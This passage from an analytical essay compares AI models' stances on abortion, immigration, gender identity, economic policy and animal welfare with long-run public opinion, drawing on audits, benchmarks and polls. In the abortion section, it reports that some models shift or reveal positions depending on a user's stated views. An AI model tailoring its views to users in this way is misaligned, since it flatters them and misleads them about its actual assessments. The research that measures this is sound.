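Pew Research Center's *Views on abortion, 1995-2026* (2026) shows a similar dip in support for keeping abortion legal in all or most cases, from 60% in 1995 to 47% in 2009. The breakdown by race from Pew Research Center (2026) implies that national support is about 60% again.

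Part of the recovery came suddenly in May 2022, when a leaked draft revealed that the Supreme Court was about to overturn *Roe* and Gallup found its first majority, 53%, for legal abortion in all or most circumstances. Hogenboom-Jones (2026), in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, reports that the country has been almost evenly divided since then, most recently 48% to 49%.

Other countries have changed much more. About two-thirds of Irish voters backed a constitutional ban on abortion in 1983, and about two-thirds voted to remove it in 2018. Argentina legalized abortion in 2020, and France made it a constitutional freedom in 2024. Poland restricted abortion further in 2020, when its constitutional court struck down one of the few remaining legal grounds for it, and 13 American states now have near-total bans.

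The direction of change in abortion law is no clearer over a longer period. In the early United States, the common law generally did not treat abortion as a crime before the woman could feel the fetus move. By 1900 nearly every state had banned it. The trend since 1800 has therefore been a century of restriction, followed by several decades of liberalization and then the present split.

Americans' views on abortion vary more clearly with education than over time. Among college graduates, 62% call abortion morally acceptable, compared with 38% of people with no more than a high-school education.

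### What models say about abortion

Most current models decline to say whether abortion should be legal. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six of them in scripted conversations. In most conversations, a simulated user first revealed a view on abortion, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, over several turns of small talk, while in others the user revealed nothing. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Each version of the conversation ran 50 times. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and counted an answer as declining if it described both sides without endorsing a view.

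| Model | Declined when the user revealed nothing | Declined overall | Range of average scores across user identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 100% | No answers |

Only GPT-5.5 regularly takes a side when the user is unknown, and its average score is 6.8. On the rough scale above, the American public is at 5.5, college graduates are at 6.4, and people with no more than a high-school education are at 4.8. The comparison assumes that the steps between the survey answers are equal, so the decimals mean little. But GPT-5.5 seems more permissive than the public and fairly close to graduates. Its skew cannot match the direction of American opinion since 1994, because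 that opinion shows hardly any overall trend.

The other five models showed almost no skew until they were given information about the user. DeepSeek then gave answers near 0 to strongly conservative users and liberal answers to everyone else, although it answered only about a quarter of the time. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to others. A view that appears or changes depending on the user seems unlikely to be an insight into the morality of abortion.

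Older results look more partisan. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models multiple-choice questions and found that they leaned pro-choice, even though every question included an option to refuse. The difference may come from newer models or from the question format. A dispute over a Washington Post test in June 2026 also concerned format. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the test found GPT-5.5 the most slanted of six models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases. The blog post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* objects that the test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side.

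In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers to political questions taken from Reddit. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for an answer with one paragraph from each side than for one that argued only their side. Someone who thinks abortion kills a child may regard an even-handed answer as a moral mistake.

### Immigration

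MIT News' *Public opinion study in Europe shows drop in anti-immigration sentiment* reports that Europeans on average became more favourable to immigration between 1981 and 2016. Devin Caughey, a political scientist who worked on the study, suggests that younger, more welcoming generations were replacing older ones. He also suggests that when immigration becomes a prominent issue, hostility and support can both grow, partly because being pro-immigrant has become "a statement of progressive identity" for some people.

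Policy and opinion have moved in both directions since then. Sweden and Germany took in large numbers of asylum seekers in 2015 and soon tightened their rules. British attitudes softened after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, then hardened as net migration reached record levels. In the United States, a majority of people polled in 2024 wanted immigration reduced, but that share fell by nearly half within a year.

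Immigration law has followed two opposite trends. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could move to another country without a passport or visa, which is almost impossible now. But governments have also become less willing to select migrants by race. The United States barred Chinese labourers in 1882 and favoured northern Europeans through national quotas in the 1920s, then abolished those quotas in 1965. The decline of racial selection fits the broad liberal trend, but the law on how many people a country should admit has become stricter since 1850.

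Models' answers on immigration are just as hard to summarize. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the study of the 2026 Swedish election, had each model complete up to 77 writing tasks on every proposal. It scored the texts from −2 (entirely opposed) to +2 (entirely in favour).

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
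| Allow immediate deportation for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Make immigrants qualify for welfare | +1.57 | +0.71 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

The scores of the five models other than Grok suggest mild support for deporting people for minor offences, which is surprising for left-leaning chatbots. They also suggest support for both a third legal gender and the repeal of an existing gender reform. This is probably because models tend to argue for a proposal when asked to write about it. One of the "neutral" prompts asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The scores are therefore poor evidence of the models' political leanings, but the gap between Grok and the rest is informative because all six had the same tasks. Grok's scores were more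 restrictive than the rest on all four migration proposals.

Models can also disagree almost completely. In *MillStone* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B always favoured sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, while Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured them 2% of the time. Both models are old, but current ones still differ. Stray and colleagues found that most models' ordinary answers pleased liberals more than conservatives on average across 20 issues, but Grok's answers on deportation pleased conservatives more. One participant complained that Claude had called the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend".

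The models don't lean clearly in one direction on specific immigration policies, and public opinion has changed direction several times, so it would be wrong to say that models in general are ahead of the public on immigration.

### Gender identity

American polling on gender identity covers only a few years, and opinion has become less accepting over that time. According to Gallup (2026), 46% of Americans called changing one's gender morally acceptable in 2021, 44% did in 2024, and 38% do now. The share who call it morally wrong rose from 51% to 57%.

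Opinion on transgender athletes has changed in the same direction. Gallup's *Two-Thirds in U.S. Prefer Birth Sex on IDs, in Athletics* reports that support for letting them play on teams that match their gender identity fell from 34% in 2021 to 26% in 2023 and 24% in 2025. Support among Democrats fell by 10 points, to 45%. In the 2025 poll, 66% of Americans wanted passports and driver's licences to show a person's sex at birth.

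Gallup first asked about changing one's gender at about the time acceptance of same-sex relations was reaching its peak, so the series may have missed an earlier rise in acceptance of changing gender. Laws across countries have not moved in a single direction either. Argentina let people change their legal gender by declaration in 2012, and Spain and Germany later adopted similar laws. Hungary ended legal gender recognition in 2020. In 2025 the British Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the country's equality law means biological sex, and President Trump ended federal recognition of gender identity in the United States.

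Kour and colleagues found that their ten models consistently favoured LGBTQ+ inclusion, but that category combines gender identity with same-sex relations, which are much more widely accepted. Models are less predictable on narrower policies. Every model in PoliticsBench, for example, declined to support lessons on gender theory. In the Swedish study, Grok argued against a third legal gender and strongly for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, and in Stray and colleagues' study its answers on transgender athletes pleased conservatives more than liberals. Yet Stanford GSB describes a survey, covering transgender rights among other topics, in which Americans of both parties rated models from Grok's developer as the second most left-leaning overall. The studies used different versions of Grok, and the survey measured perceived slant rather than the positions the models took.

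None of these studies tested a model on Gallup's questions, so the size of any gap between models and the public is unknown. If a model rates changing one's gender as morally acceptable, it differs from most Americans, and public opinion has moved further from that view since 2021.

### Why broad liberalism does not decide these issues

Huemer's broad liberalism includes the moral equality of persons, but it does not settle who counts as a person. Many opponents of abortion argue that a fetus has equal dignity, and that denying it protection repeats the past exclusion of classes of human beings. Supporters of abortion rights argue that forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy denies her equal control over her own body. Deciding that the fetus is a person would not end the dispute. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined waking up connected to a famous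 violinist who needed her kidneys for nine months. She argued that she would be morally permitted to disconnect herself, even though the violinist was plainly a person, because his right to life did not include a right to use her body.

Liberals disagree about immigration for a different reason, since they agree that migrants are persons. Joseph Carens compared citizenship of a rich country to a feudal privilege, because both give people enormous advantages by birth. Huemer himself argues that restricting immigration is harmful coercion and usually wrong. Other liberals, such as Christopher Heath Wellman, reply that freedom of association entitles citizens to refuse new members, much as a club can. Opposition to "gratuitous" coercion doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether border controls are gratuitous.

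On gender identity, broad liberalism implies that violence against transgender people is wrong and that adults should have wide freedom to live as they choose. It is less helpful in deciding who should compete in women's sport, where some people's claims to inclusion conflict with others' claims to fair competition. The treatment of minors depends partly on medical evidence, so moral principles alone cannot settle it.

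A moral realist can still believe each of these questions has a correct answer. But if both sides accept broad liberalism, its spread is not evidence for either side's answer.

### An early trend or a passing fashion

A realist can also reply that the public has not caught up yet, since opinion that has been flat so far may still change. American acceptance of same-sex relations, for example, hardly rose between 1973 and 1990. A model that accepted them in 1990 would have seemed to share the opinions of a small educated group, but three decades later it would have agreed with most of the country.

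Anyone can make this reply. An opponent of abortion can also say that the public has not yet recognized the fetus as a person, and cite abolition as a precedent. To be useful, the reply needs predictions that would fail if the view were only a fashion.

Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues found in *Trends in public opinion* that liberals and conservatives in the United States moved in the same direction on the moral issues studied, with liberals ahead. They attribute this to the kinds of argument that persuade both groups. If acceptance of changing one's gender were early in such a trend, Republicans should be slowly becoming more accepting. Instead, their acceptance fell from 22% to 5% between 2021 and 2026. Over the same period, it fell from 48% to 42% among independents and from 67% to 60% among Democrats. The Democratic drop is recent and may be noise, since 71% accepted it in 2025. Even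 so, the pattern looks more like the start of a conservative trend than of a liberal one.

Among Americans, 68% of those aged 18 to 34 consider abortion morally acceptable, compared with only 37% of those aged 55 and over. This gap does not by itself show that the national figure will rise. It will rise as the young replace their elders if they keep their views, but it may not if people become more restrictive as they age. Researchers can find out which is happening by tracking people born in the same years through later surveys, which takes a decade or more. Most American adults today were children or unborn in 1975, yet this replacement has changed the overall survey result only modestly, which counts against predicting a rise.

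A shift in opinion is also better evidence of a lasting trend if it continues under both permissive and restrictive governments. Voters often react against whatever policy is in force, asking for less immigration when it is high and objecting to restrictions once they take effect. Political scientists call this thermostatic opinion. The American swings on immigration fit this pattern, as does the jump in support for legal abortion in 2022.

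Finally, the view has to spread beyond the people who held it first. On abortion, a realist who thinks GPT-5.5 is ahead of the public could predict that by 2046 acceptance will have risen well above 38% among Americans without a college education and will not have fallen among graduates. If the view were a fashion, acceptance would fall among graduates too, and if it were specific to one class, the gap between the two groups would stay about the same.

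## Economic policy

American pollsters have asked about taxing the rich since 1939, so their surveys should show any long-term trend in opinion on economic policy. European opinion has moved far to the left on social issues since 1981 but has moved much less on economics, and on one economic measure it has moved slightly to the right.

### How models weigh economic outcomes

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge many invented packages that differ in several features at once. Their answers show how much each feature matters to them.

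Chupilkin told GPT-4o mini that it was a minister or central-bank governor deciding whether to adopt a policy. The five policies were a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate change, a cut in trade barriers, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each prompt included a higher or lower forecast for each of seven outcomes, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations per policy and 640 in all. The model rated every combination 100 times, from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt), and Chupilkin used a regression to estimate each outcome's separate effect on the rating.

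| Forecast | Change in the rating |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Higher risk of bank stress | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher growth | +2.9 |

Unemployment also had the largest effect on the ratings of four other models, which rated only the stimulus. Unemployment lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating by almost 42 points. Chupilkin concludes that the models lean left on economic policy.

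The order of the weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how far apart the two versions of each forecast were. Both growth forecasts were above the baseline, the "lower" one by 0.5 percentage points and the "higher" one by 2, so the model compared a small gain with a larger one, whereas inequality either rose or fell. A person with fairly ordinary politics might also care more about the difference in inequality. Chupilkin did not give the scenarios to voters or economists, so the experiment measures the models' priorities but not whether they are skewed relative to those groups. The policy with the highest average rating was the cut in trade barriers, which free-market liberals have wanted since Adam Smith.

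### Predicting economic results

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested 20 models on questions with published answers. They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each about whether one thing raises or lowers another. They selected the 1,056 on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, a supporter of free markets expects a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while a supporter of intervention may expect it not to.

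In 878 of these cases, the published result matched one side's expectation. The interventionists were right in 507 and the free-marketeers in 371. On average, the models predicted the result correctly 70.3% of the time when it favoured intervention and 59.8% of the time when it favoured the market. Seventeen of the 20 models showed a gap in this direction. The gap was widest on healthcare, at 20 points, and almost absent on trade, at 1 point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the market side was right.

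Much of this gap may not be bias, because a forecaster who had noticed that published results favour intervention somewhat more often, and who leaned that way when unsure, would produce the same pattern. Error rates of about 30% on 507 cases and about 40% on 371 cases each come to roughly 150 mistakes. Among predictions that matched either side's expectation, 59.5% were interventionist, compared with 57.7% of the real results. Lee and colleagues still found a gap of 9.5 points when they compared cases of similar difficulty, but a forecaster with this habit would show a gap there too. A small lean remains, since 15 of the 20 models made more mistakes in the interventionist direction than in the market direction.

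These are also predictions rather than values. Someone can believe that a higher minimum wage reduces employment and still support it, because the workers who keep their jobs earn more.

### Dividing a social budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had four models each divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times per country. The models' allocations looked very different from European budgets.

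| Area | Models' average share | Approximate real share |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 14–15% | 40–45% |
| Health | 19% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 8–9% | 1–3% |
| Family and children | 6% | 8–10% |

Some of the difference comes from the list of areas, which included education, justice and the environment. These take up little or none of the real budgets used for comparison, and the models gave about 40% of the money to areas outside this table. But even within the table's five areas, the models gave pensions about a quarter of the money, compared with about half in the real budgets.

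Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue that the bias is "not reducible to a left-right axis", since a left-wing planner would be unlikely to cut pensions. They think the models follow public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions. The prompts may have added to the bias, because they mentioned housing problems in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain. But the prompts also mentioned ageing populations, and the models still gave pensions far less than governments do.

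### Models and political parties

None of these three experiments compares models with voters or politicians. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares them with political parties in three countries. In the Netherlands, the models fell between about 4 and 6 on an economic axis from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The paper calls the models centre-left because Dutch social democrats and social liberals are in the same range, but this range is also near the middle of the scale. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), all the models scored on the economic left of the Political Compass quiz. Barmettler found that models leaned left on general questions but not on actual Swiss referenda.

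Models that prefer a left-wing party do not always prefer left-wing economics. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had seven small open models write pairs of articles from opposing viewpoints and then choose the one they preferred, with the labels removed. All seven preferred Democratic articles to Republican ones. Given a socialist and a capitalist article on the same financial headline, Cohere's model chose the capitalist one 55% of the time, Mistral's chose each about equally often, and Alibaba's Qwen chose the socialist one 67% of the time.

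These results suggest that most models are moderately left of centre on economics, at least on general questions. This lean is less consistent than their lean on religion and self-expression.

### Absolute and relative opinion in Europe

*Policy Ideology in European Mass Publics, 1981–2016* (Caughey, O'Grady and Warshaw, 2019), which found opinion on immigration softening over that period, also covers economics. The study combined nearly 2.7 million survey responses from 27 countries. It separated absolute economic questions, about what the government should do (for instance, whether it should provide for the unemployed), from relative ones, about whether the government should do more or less than it does now.

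A voter who thinks the state should spend 25% of national income on welfare will tell a pollster that it should spend more if it currently spends 20%, and less if it spends 30%. Her answer to this relative question depends on current spending, even though her absolute opinion stays the same. Norway's public, for example, was further left than those of Britain, Italy and Hungary on whether the government should provide for the unemployed, but leaned right on whether to spend more on them, probably because Norway's benefits are already generous.

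The trends were as follows:

- On social issues such as homosexuality and gender equality, Europeans became much more liberal throughout the period.
- On immigration the softening was modest and had stalled by the 2010s.
- On absolute economic questions they became slightly more conservative. Most of the shift came in the 1980s. Opinion moved sharply left during the 2008 financial crisis but had moved back by 2016.
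- On relative economic questions they have moved left since the mid-1990s.

A model that favours more redistribution in principle than Europeans do is therefore slightly against the trend, while a model that favours more spending than at present is in line with it. A realist will prefer the second comparison, but it is the weaker one. Caughey and colleagues suggest that Europeans asked for more spending because governments had been cutting welfare programmes. This kind of thermostatic opinion would be expected to reverse if governments started spending more, so it does not look like the gradual discovery of a moral truth.

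Relative questions, such as whether the government should spend more, are also awkward for a model because it has no home country to use as a baseline. The same "yes" would imply very different welfare states for users in Copenhagen and Houston.

Comparing countries counts just as strongly against the idea that left-wing economics belongs with the rest of moral progress. Denmark and the Netherlands have some of the most socially liberal publics in Europe, and Greece has one of the more conservative. Yet Greeks are well to the left of the Danes and the Dutch on economics.

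### Younger Europeans

O'Grady (2022), in *Is ideological polarisation by age group growing in Europe?*, used the same method on surveys from 1981 to 2018 and found that young Europeans are closer to libertarians than to socialists. In 20 of the 27 countries, people aged 18 to 27 were more liberal than people aged 68 to 77 on social issues but more opposed to taxes and government spending. Denmark was the only country with any sign that the young wanted higher taxes and spending than the old. We might expect that pattern in more countries if opinion were moving left on economics. On absolute economic questions, the age gap had become very small.

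There is some evidence of a leftward trend, since people who came of age in the late 2000s were further left on taxes and spending than those who came of age a decade earlier had been at the same age. Older Europeans moved left even faster after the financial crisis, so the young still looked more conservative by comparison. Opinion on taxes and spending changes mostly when all generations react to the same events, so the views of the young are a poor guide to how it will change.

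### Redistribution in American surveys

The General Social Survey asks Americans whether the government should reduce income differences between rich and poor. The scale runs from 1 (it should) to 7 (it should not concern itself with this). The unweighted counts in *eqwlth*, the codebook page for this question, give these shares of those who chose a number:

| Year | In favour (1–3) | Middle (4) | Opposed (5–7) |
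|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| 1994 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 2018 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 2024 | 54% | 15% | 31% |

Opposition was the same in 2024 as in 1978. RAND (2014) found that the average answer stayed between 3.5 and 3.9 from 1978 to 2014, and AP-NORC's *Inequality* (2015) also describes support as fairly stable over three decades.

The survey's move from interviews to the web may explain part of the rise in support since 2018. Between 2018 and 2021, the share choosing 1 rose from 23% to 33%, but the share choosing 7 also rose, from 11% to 16%. People may be more willing to pick the ends of a scale when no interviewer is present.

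A realist could get more support from an older question, which asks whether the government should redistribute wealth by heavy taxes on the rich. Gallup traces it to a 1939 poll for *Fortune* magazine, in which 35% said yes and 54% said no. Common Dreams (2015) reports that 45% said yes in 1998 and 52% in 2015. Gallup's *Americans Divided on Taxing the Rich to Redistribute Wealth* put the share at 47% in 2011. Support rose 17 points in 76 years, but these figures don't show what happened between 1939 and 1998. The meaning of "heavy" may also have changed, since the top federal income tax rate was 79% in 1939 and about 40% in 2015.

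Some left-wing positions on tax already have majority support. In September 2025, Gallup found 63% in favour of raising income tax rates on upper-income Americans to reduce the federal debt. A January poll (YouGov, 2026) found majorities for taxing billionaires more and for federal action to reduce wealth inequality. A model that expressed these views would agree with most of the public.

In a February poll (YouGov, 2026), 43% of Americans wanted less federal spending overall and 28% wanted more. But 69% wanted more spending on Social Security, the public pension system, and 64% wanted more on aid to the poor. A model that called for more spending would look left-wing on overall spending but mainstream on these two areas.

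### The growth of the welfare state

One objection is that these surveys start too late. In 1900 even the more generous European governments spent only 1% or 2% of national income on pensions, health and poor relief. Germany had introduced compulsory health and old-age insurance in the 1880s, Britain began paying old-age pensions in 1909, and the United States created Social Security in 1935. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite figures showing that social protection in the European Union averaged 27.3% of gross domestic product by 2024. A moral realist could call this one of the largest moral changes of the century, and it went in the direction models lean.

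But government spending is a practice, and practices can change for reasons other than a change in beliefs. Spending rose partly because populations aged, medicine became more expensive, and governments learned during two world wars how to collect much more tax. If falling murder rates and the conquest of colonies are poor evidence of what people believed, then so is the size of a government's budget.

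Economic practice has also moved in more than one direction. Nineteenth-century liberals abolished serfdom, broke the guilds' control over who could practise a trade, and cut tariffs. Since about 1980, many governments have lowered their top tax rates and sold off state industries. For much of the past two centuries, markets became freer and welfare states grew, so either trend could reasonably be called the long-term direction of economic policy.

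Belief has changed in one area, public pensions. Hardly any party in a rich democracy now proposes to abolish them, and O'Grady found that majorities of both young and old Europeans want to spend more on them. That change looks durable, and it spread across classes and countries. But it gives little support to the models' skew, because the public already holds this view. The models also cut pensions more than any other area in the budget experiment.

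### Education and redistribution

If the skew does not follow a trend, the natural alternative explanation is that models picked it up from educated people. That would be easy to believe on social issues, but it is less convincing on economics, where educated people are not reliably on the left.

In *Educational Polarization in American Politics*, Zingher (2026) calculated average positions from American election surveys between 2012 and 2024. Negative numbers indicate positions more liberal than average.

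| Highest level of education | Economic policy | Social policy |
|---|---|---|
| Some high school | −0.14 | 0.47 |
| High-school diploma | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Advanced degree | −0.13 | −0.37 |

Social liberalism rises steadily with education, but economic liberalism does not. Americans with an advanced degree are about as liberal on economics as those who never finished high school, and people with only a bachelor's degree are slightly to the right of both. White graduates as a group have been moving left. Marginal Revolution's *What Explains Educational Polarization Among White Voters?* (2023) quotes research that dates this shift to the mid-2000s, which is recent enough that it could still turn out to be a fashion.

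In Western Europe, educated people are more likely to oppose redistribution. Times Higher Education's *Graduates ‘more likely to oppose redistribution of income’* (2018) describes research in which graduates were less supportive of redistribution in every country examined. One explanation is self-interest, since graduates earn more, but Gelepithis and Giani (2020), in *Inclusion without Solidarity*, argue that university education reduces support for redistribution mostly for reasons other than its effect on income.

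*Redistribution attitudes and vote choice across the educational divide* (Attewell, 2021) found that in 15 Western European countries, people with more education were less willing than those with less education to give the state a large role in maintaining living standards. But they took a kinder view of people who claim benefits and were less likely to suspect them of cheating. Either group could be called left-wing on welfare, so a test of models should ask about both the size of the welfare state and the people who use it.

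A left-wing economic skew therefore resembles the views of Americans with advanced degrees more than those of educated Westerners in general. It may resemble the views of an even narrower group, people who studied cultural or communicative subjects. Zingher cites research showing that they are more progressive than people who studied economic or technical subjects, and they probably write more of the essays and journalism that models learn from. No study here compares models with them directly. If their writing is the source of the skew, a model answering in German should still be to the left of German graduates on redistribution.

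### What the realist reply covers

The realist reply can explain why models' answers give poor people the same moral standing as rich people. Until 1918, British men who received poor relief could lose their right to vote, a rule that hardly anyone would now defend. The spread of broad liberalism included the abolition of that rule and, arguably, the idea that a society owes some support to members who cannot support themselves. But models' answers match public opinion on both points, so they show no skew that needs defending.

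The reply does not apply to how much a government should tax and redistribute. European opinion has moved slightly away from the models' positions on the absolute measure, American opinion has moved little since 1978, and the leftward shift on the relative measure is probably a reaction to policy. The 1939 question is the best evidence for a long trend, but it provides only a few readings from one country, which are too few to support a conclusion.

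A model could still be right about economic policy where the public is wrong. Many of these disputes are partly about facts, such as how many jobs a $25 minimum wage would eliminate, and a model trained on thousands of economics papers may answer such questions more accurately than most voters would. Research on employment and wages, not the history of moral opinion, would help settle such a dispute.

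## The treatment of animals

In 1869 the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky described human benevolence as an expanding circle. It first includes only the family, then a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally it affects how people treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer borrowed the image for *The Expanding Circle* (1981), and philosophers now use "moral circle" to mean the beings whose interests people take into account. If Lecky's order is right, a model whose values follow moral progress should care about animals more than the public does.

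In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argued that suffering matters equally regardless of species. The book made "speciesism" a familiar word in ethics. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) defines it as discrimination based on species membership. Someone who would save a human before a chimpanzee because the human has richer plans and relationships isn't necessarily a speciesist, but someone who would do so even if the two had equal mental abilities probably is.

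Huemer's broad liberalism doesn't clearly cover animals. It calls for the moral equality of persons, and few people regard chickens as persons. But it also opposes gratuitous violence, and Huemer argues in *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism* (2019) that buying factory-farmed meat, as most people do, is seriously wrong.

### American opinion since 2001

Americans have become much less willing to accept medical testing on animals, but their views on fur have hardly changed.

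| Share calling it morally acceptable | 2001 | 2008 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical testing on animals | Almost two-thirds | 56% | Under half, a record low |
| Buying and wearing fur | About 60% | 54% | 57% |

The 2026 figures are from Gallup, and the 2008 figures are from *Gallup Values And Beliefs Survey*, a summary by the animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics.

The decline in acceptance of animal testing looks like a lasting trend, because it has continued for 25 years and spread across the parties. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* reports that Republicans' acceptance has fallen towards Democrats' lower level, and that younger adults accept testing less than older ones do. Acceptance of fur also fell significantly in the seven years to 2008, and at that point the decline could have looked like a similar trend. But acceptance then recovered,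 and young Americans are now the age group most accepting of fur.

Answers to a broader question give some sign of growing concern for animals. Gallup (2015) found that 32% of Americans thought animals deserve the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, up from 25% in both 2003 and 2008. Only 497 people answered in 2015, and many of those who chose this view can't have meant it literally. *One-third of Americans think animals should have the same rights as people*, in The Week, compares the result with a 2012 poll in which 5% of Americans said they were vegetarians.

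Opinion also differs between countries. *Public Attitudes Toward Animal Research*, an older comparison of 15 nations by Pifer, Shimizu and Pifer, found relatively little opposition to animal research in the United States and Japan and much more in France, Belgium and Britain. So a model slightly ahead of American opinion on this subject might still have been behind French opinion.

### Welfare laws and meat production

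The law has moved towards protecting animals for two centuries. Britain's Parliament passed an act against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and banned bull-baiting and cockfighting in 1835. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012, and in 2018 Californians voted to require more space for hens, pigs and calves.

Practice has moved in the opposite direction from attitudes and laws. The world now produces about five times as much meat as in 1961, though its population is less than three times as large. Jotautaitė and colleagues cite estimates that people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals a year, along with over 100 billion farmed fish.

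What people do is weak evidence of what they believe, about animals as about colonies. Much of the growth in meat consumption came from people who had always wanted meat and could finally afford it. But buying meat is better evidence of ordinary people's beliefs than conquest was, because governments and armies carried out conquest, whereas most people in rich countries buy meat themselves, often several times a week, and could buy something else.

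Votes are better evidence of people's moral views than their diets are, because people can vote for a ban without the willpower it takes to stop eating meat. In 2022, 79% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on animal experiments and 63% rejected an end to factory farming. Gallup (2003) found that a clear majority of Americans wanted strict laws on the treatment of farm animals, while most opposed banning hunting or medical research on animals. The long trend is against cruelty, and it is clearly against using animals at all only for a few uses, such as medical testing.

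### Where the circle has shrunk

The essayist Gwern Branwen objects in *The Narrowing Circle* that the moral circle has also lost members. People once believed they owed duties to gods, ancestors and sacred animals, and most educated Westerners no longer recognise these duties. The Greek historian Diodorus described an Egyptian crowd killing a Roman who had accidentally killed a cat. The number of kinds of being that people think they must not wrong may well have fallen.

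The usual reply is that people stopped believing in the gods, not that they decided gods don't matter. This change in factual belief also explains why sacred animals lost their protection, which depended on the gods. Reverence for a species did not always help individual animals. Egyptians raised huge numbers of ibises to kill and mummify as offerings.

The reply is weaker for ancestors, because a person can believe that the dead no longer exist and still think it wrong to break a promise to them. People who have dropped such duties may therefore have changed their moral views. A narrower description of Lecky's circle is that concern has spread to more beings that can suffer, while many duties that don't depend on suffering have lapsed. A model with secular values that include concern for pigs would match both changes, but only the first is an expansion.

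### Educated opinion and animal research

Animal research is an unusually good test because more educated Americans are more likely to support it, even though the trend is towards opposing it. In 2018 Pew Research Center found that 59% of people with a postgraduate degree favoured using animals in scientific research, compared with 40% of people with no more than a high-school education. An earlier Pew survey also found the most support among postgraduates and people who had studied science.

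A model that copies educated people will match the direction of the trend on divorce and homosexuality, even if it doesn't follow whatever drives the trend. On animal research, educated people's views go against the trend, so a model's answer would show which of the two it resembles. Educated people may still be right about animal research, since they may know more about what it achieves.

A second test is whether a model objects to the treatment of farm animals more than educated people do, most of whom eat meat. A model that extends the historical trend of moral progress should object more, while one that only repeats educated people's opinions should share any mistakes they make about farming.

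### Recognising and condemning speciesism

Jotautaitė and colleagues built SpeciesismBench from 1,003 first-person statements covering 44 species and eight kinds of speciesism. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements and human reviewers checked them. In a typical one, the speaker loves a new jacket made from genuine pig skin. Seventeen models labelled each statement as speciesist or not and, in a separate task, as morally wrong or acceptable. On average, they labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong.

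| Model | Called speciesist | Called morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 89% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 47% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 21% |

A model can know what Singer means by speciesism without agreeing with him, just as a person can recognise a remark as monarchist without thinking it wrong, so the gap between the columns isn't hypocrisy. The results do count against the idea that models reach progressive views because they are intelligent. More capable models were no more likely to condemn the statements, and condemnation fell with each of three successive Gemini versions.

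The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% of those about hunting, 30% of those about leather and 28% of those about meat. This order matches Western custom better than the harm to animals, since far more animals die for meat than for fur. No people judged the same statements, so the percentages don't show whether models are stricter than the public.

In another part of the study, four models continued phrases about killing, processing or eating animals. They objected 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but went along with the phrase about 59% of the time when it was a pig, cow or chicken. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception and objected to most of the phrases about pigs, cows and chickens too.

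### Models and people on the same questions

Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models three tests that psychologists had already used on Americans. The first was a speciesism scale, with items such as whether humans have the right to use animals however they want. Scores run from 1 (least speciesist) to 7 (most). Americans averaged 3.6, and the models ranged from 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick. Six of the seven models also scored below the average for American women, who scored lower than men.

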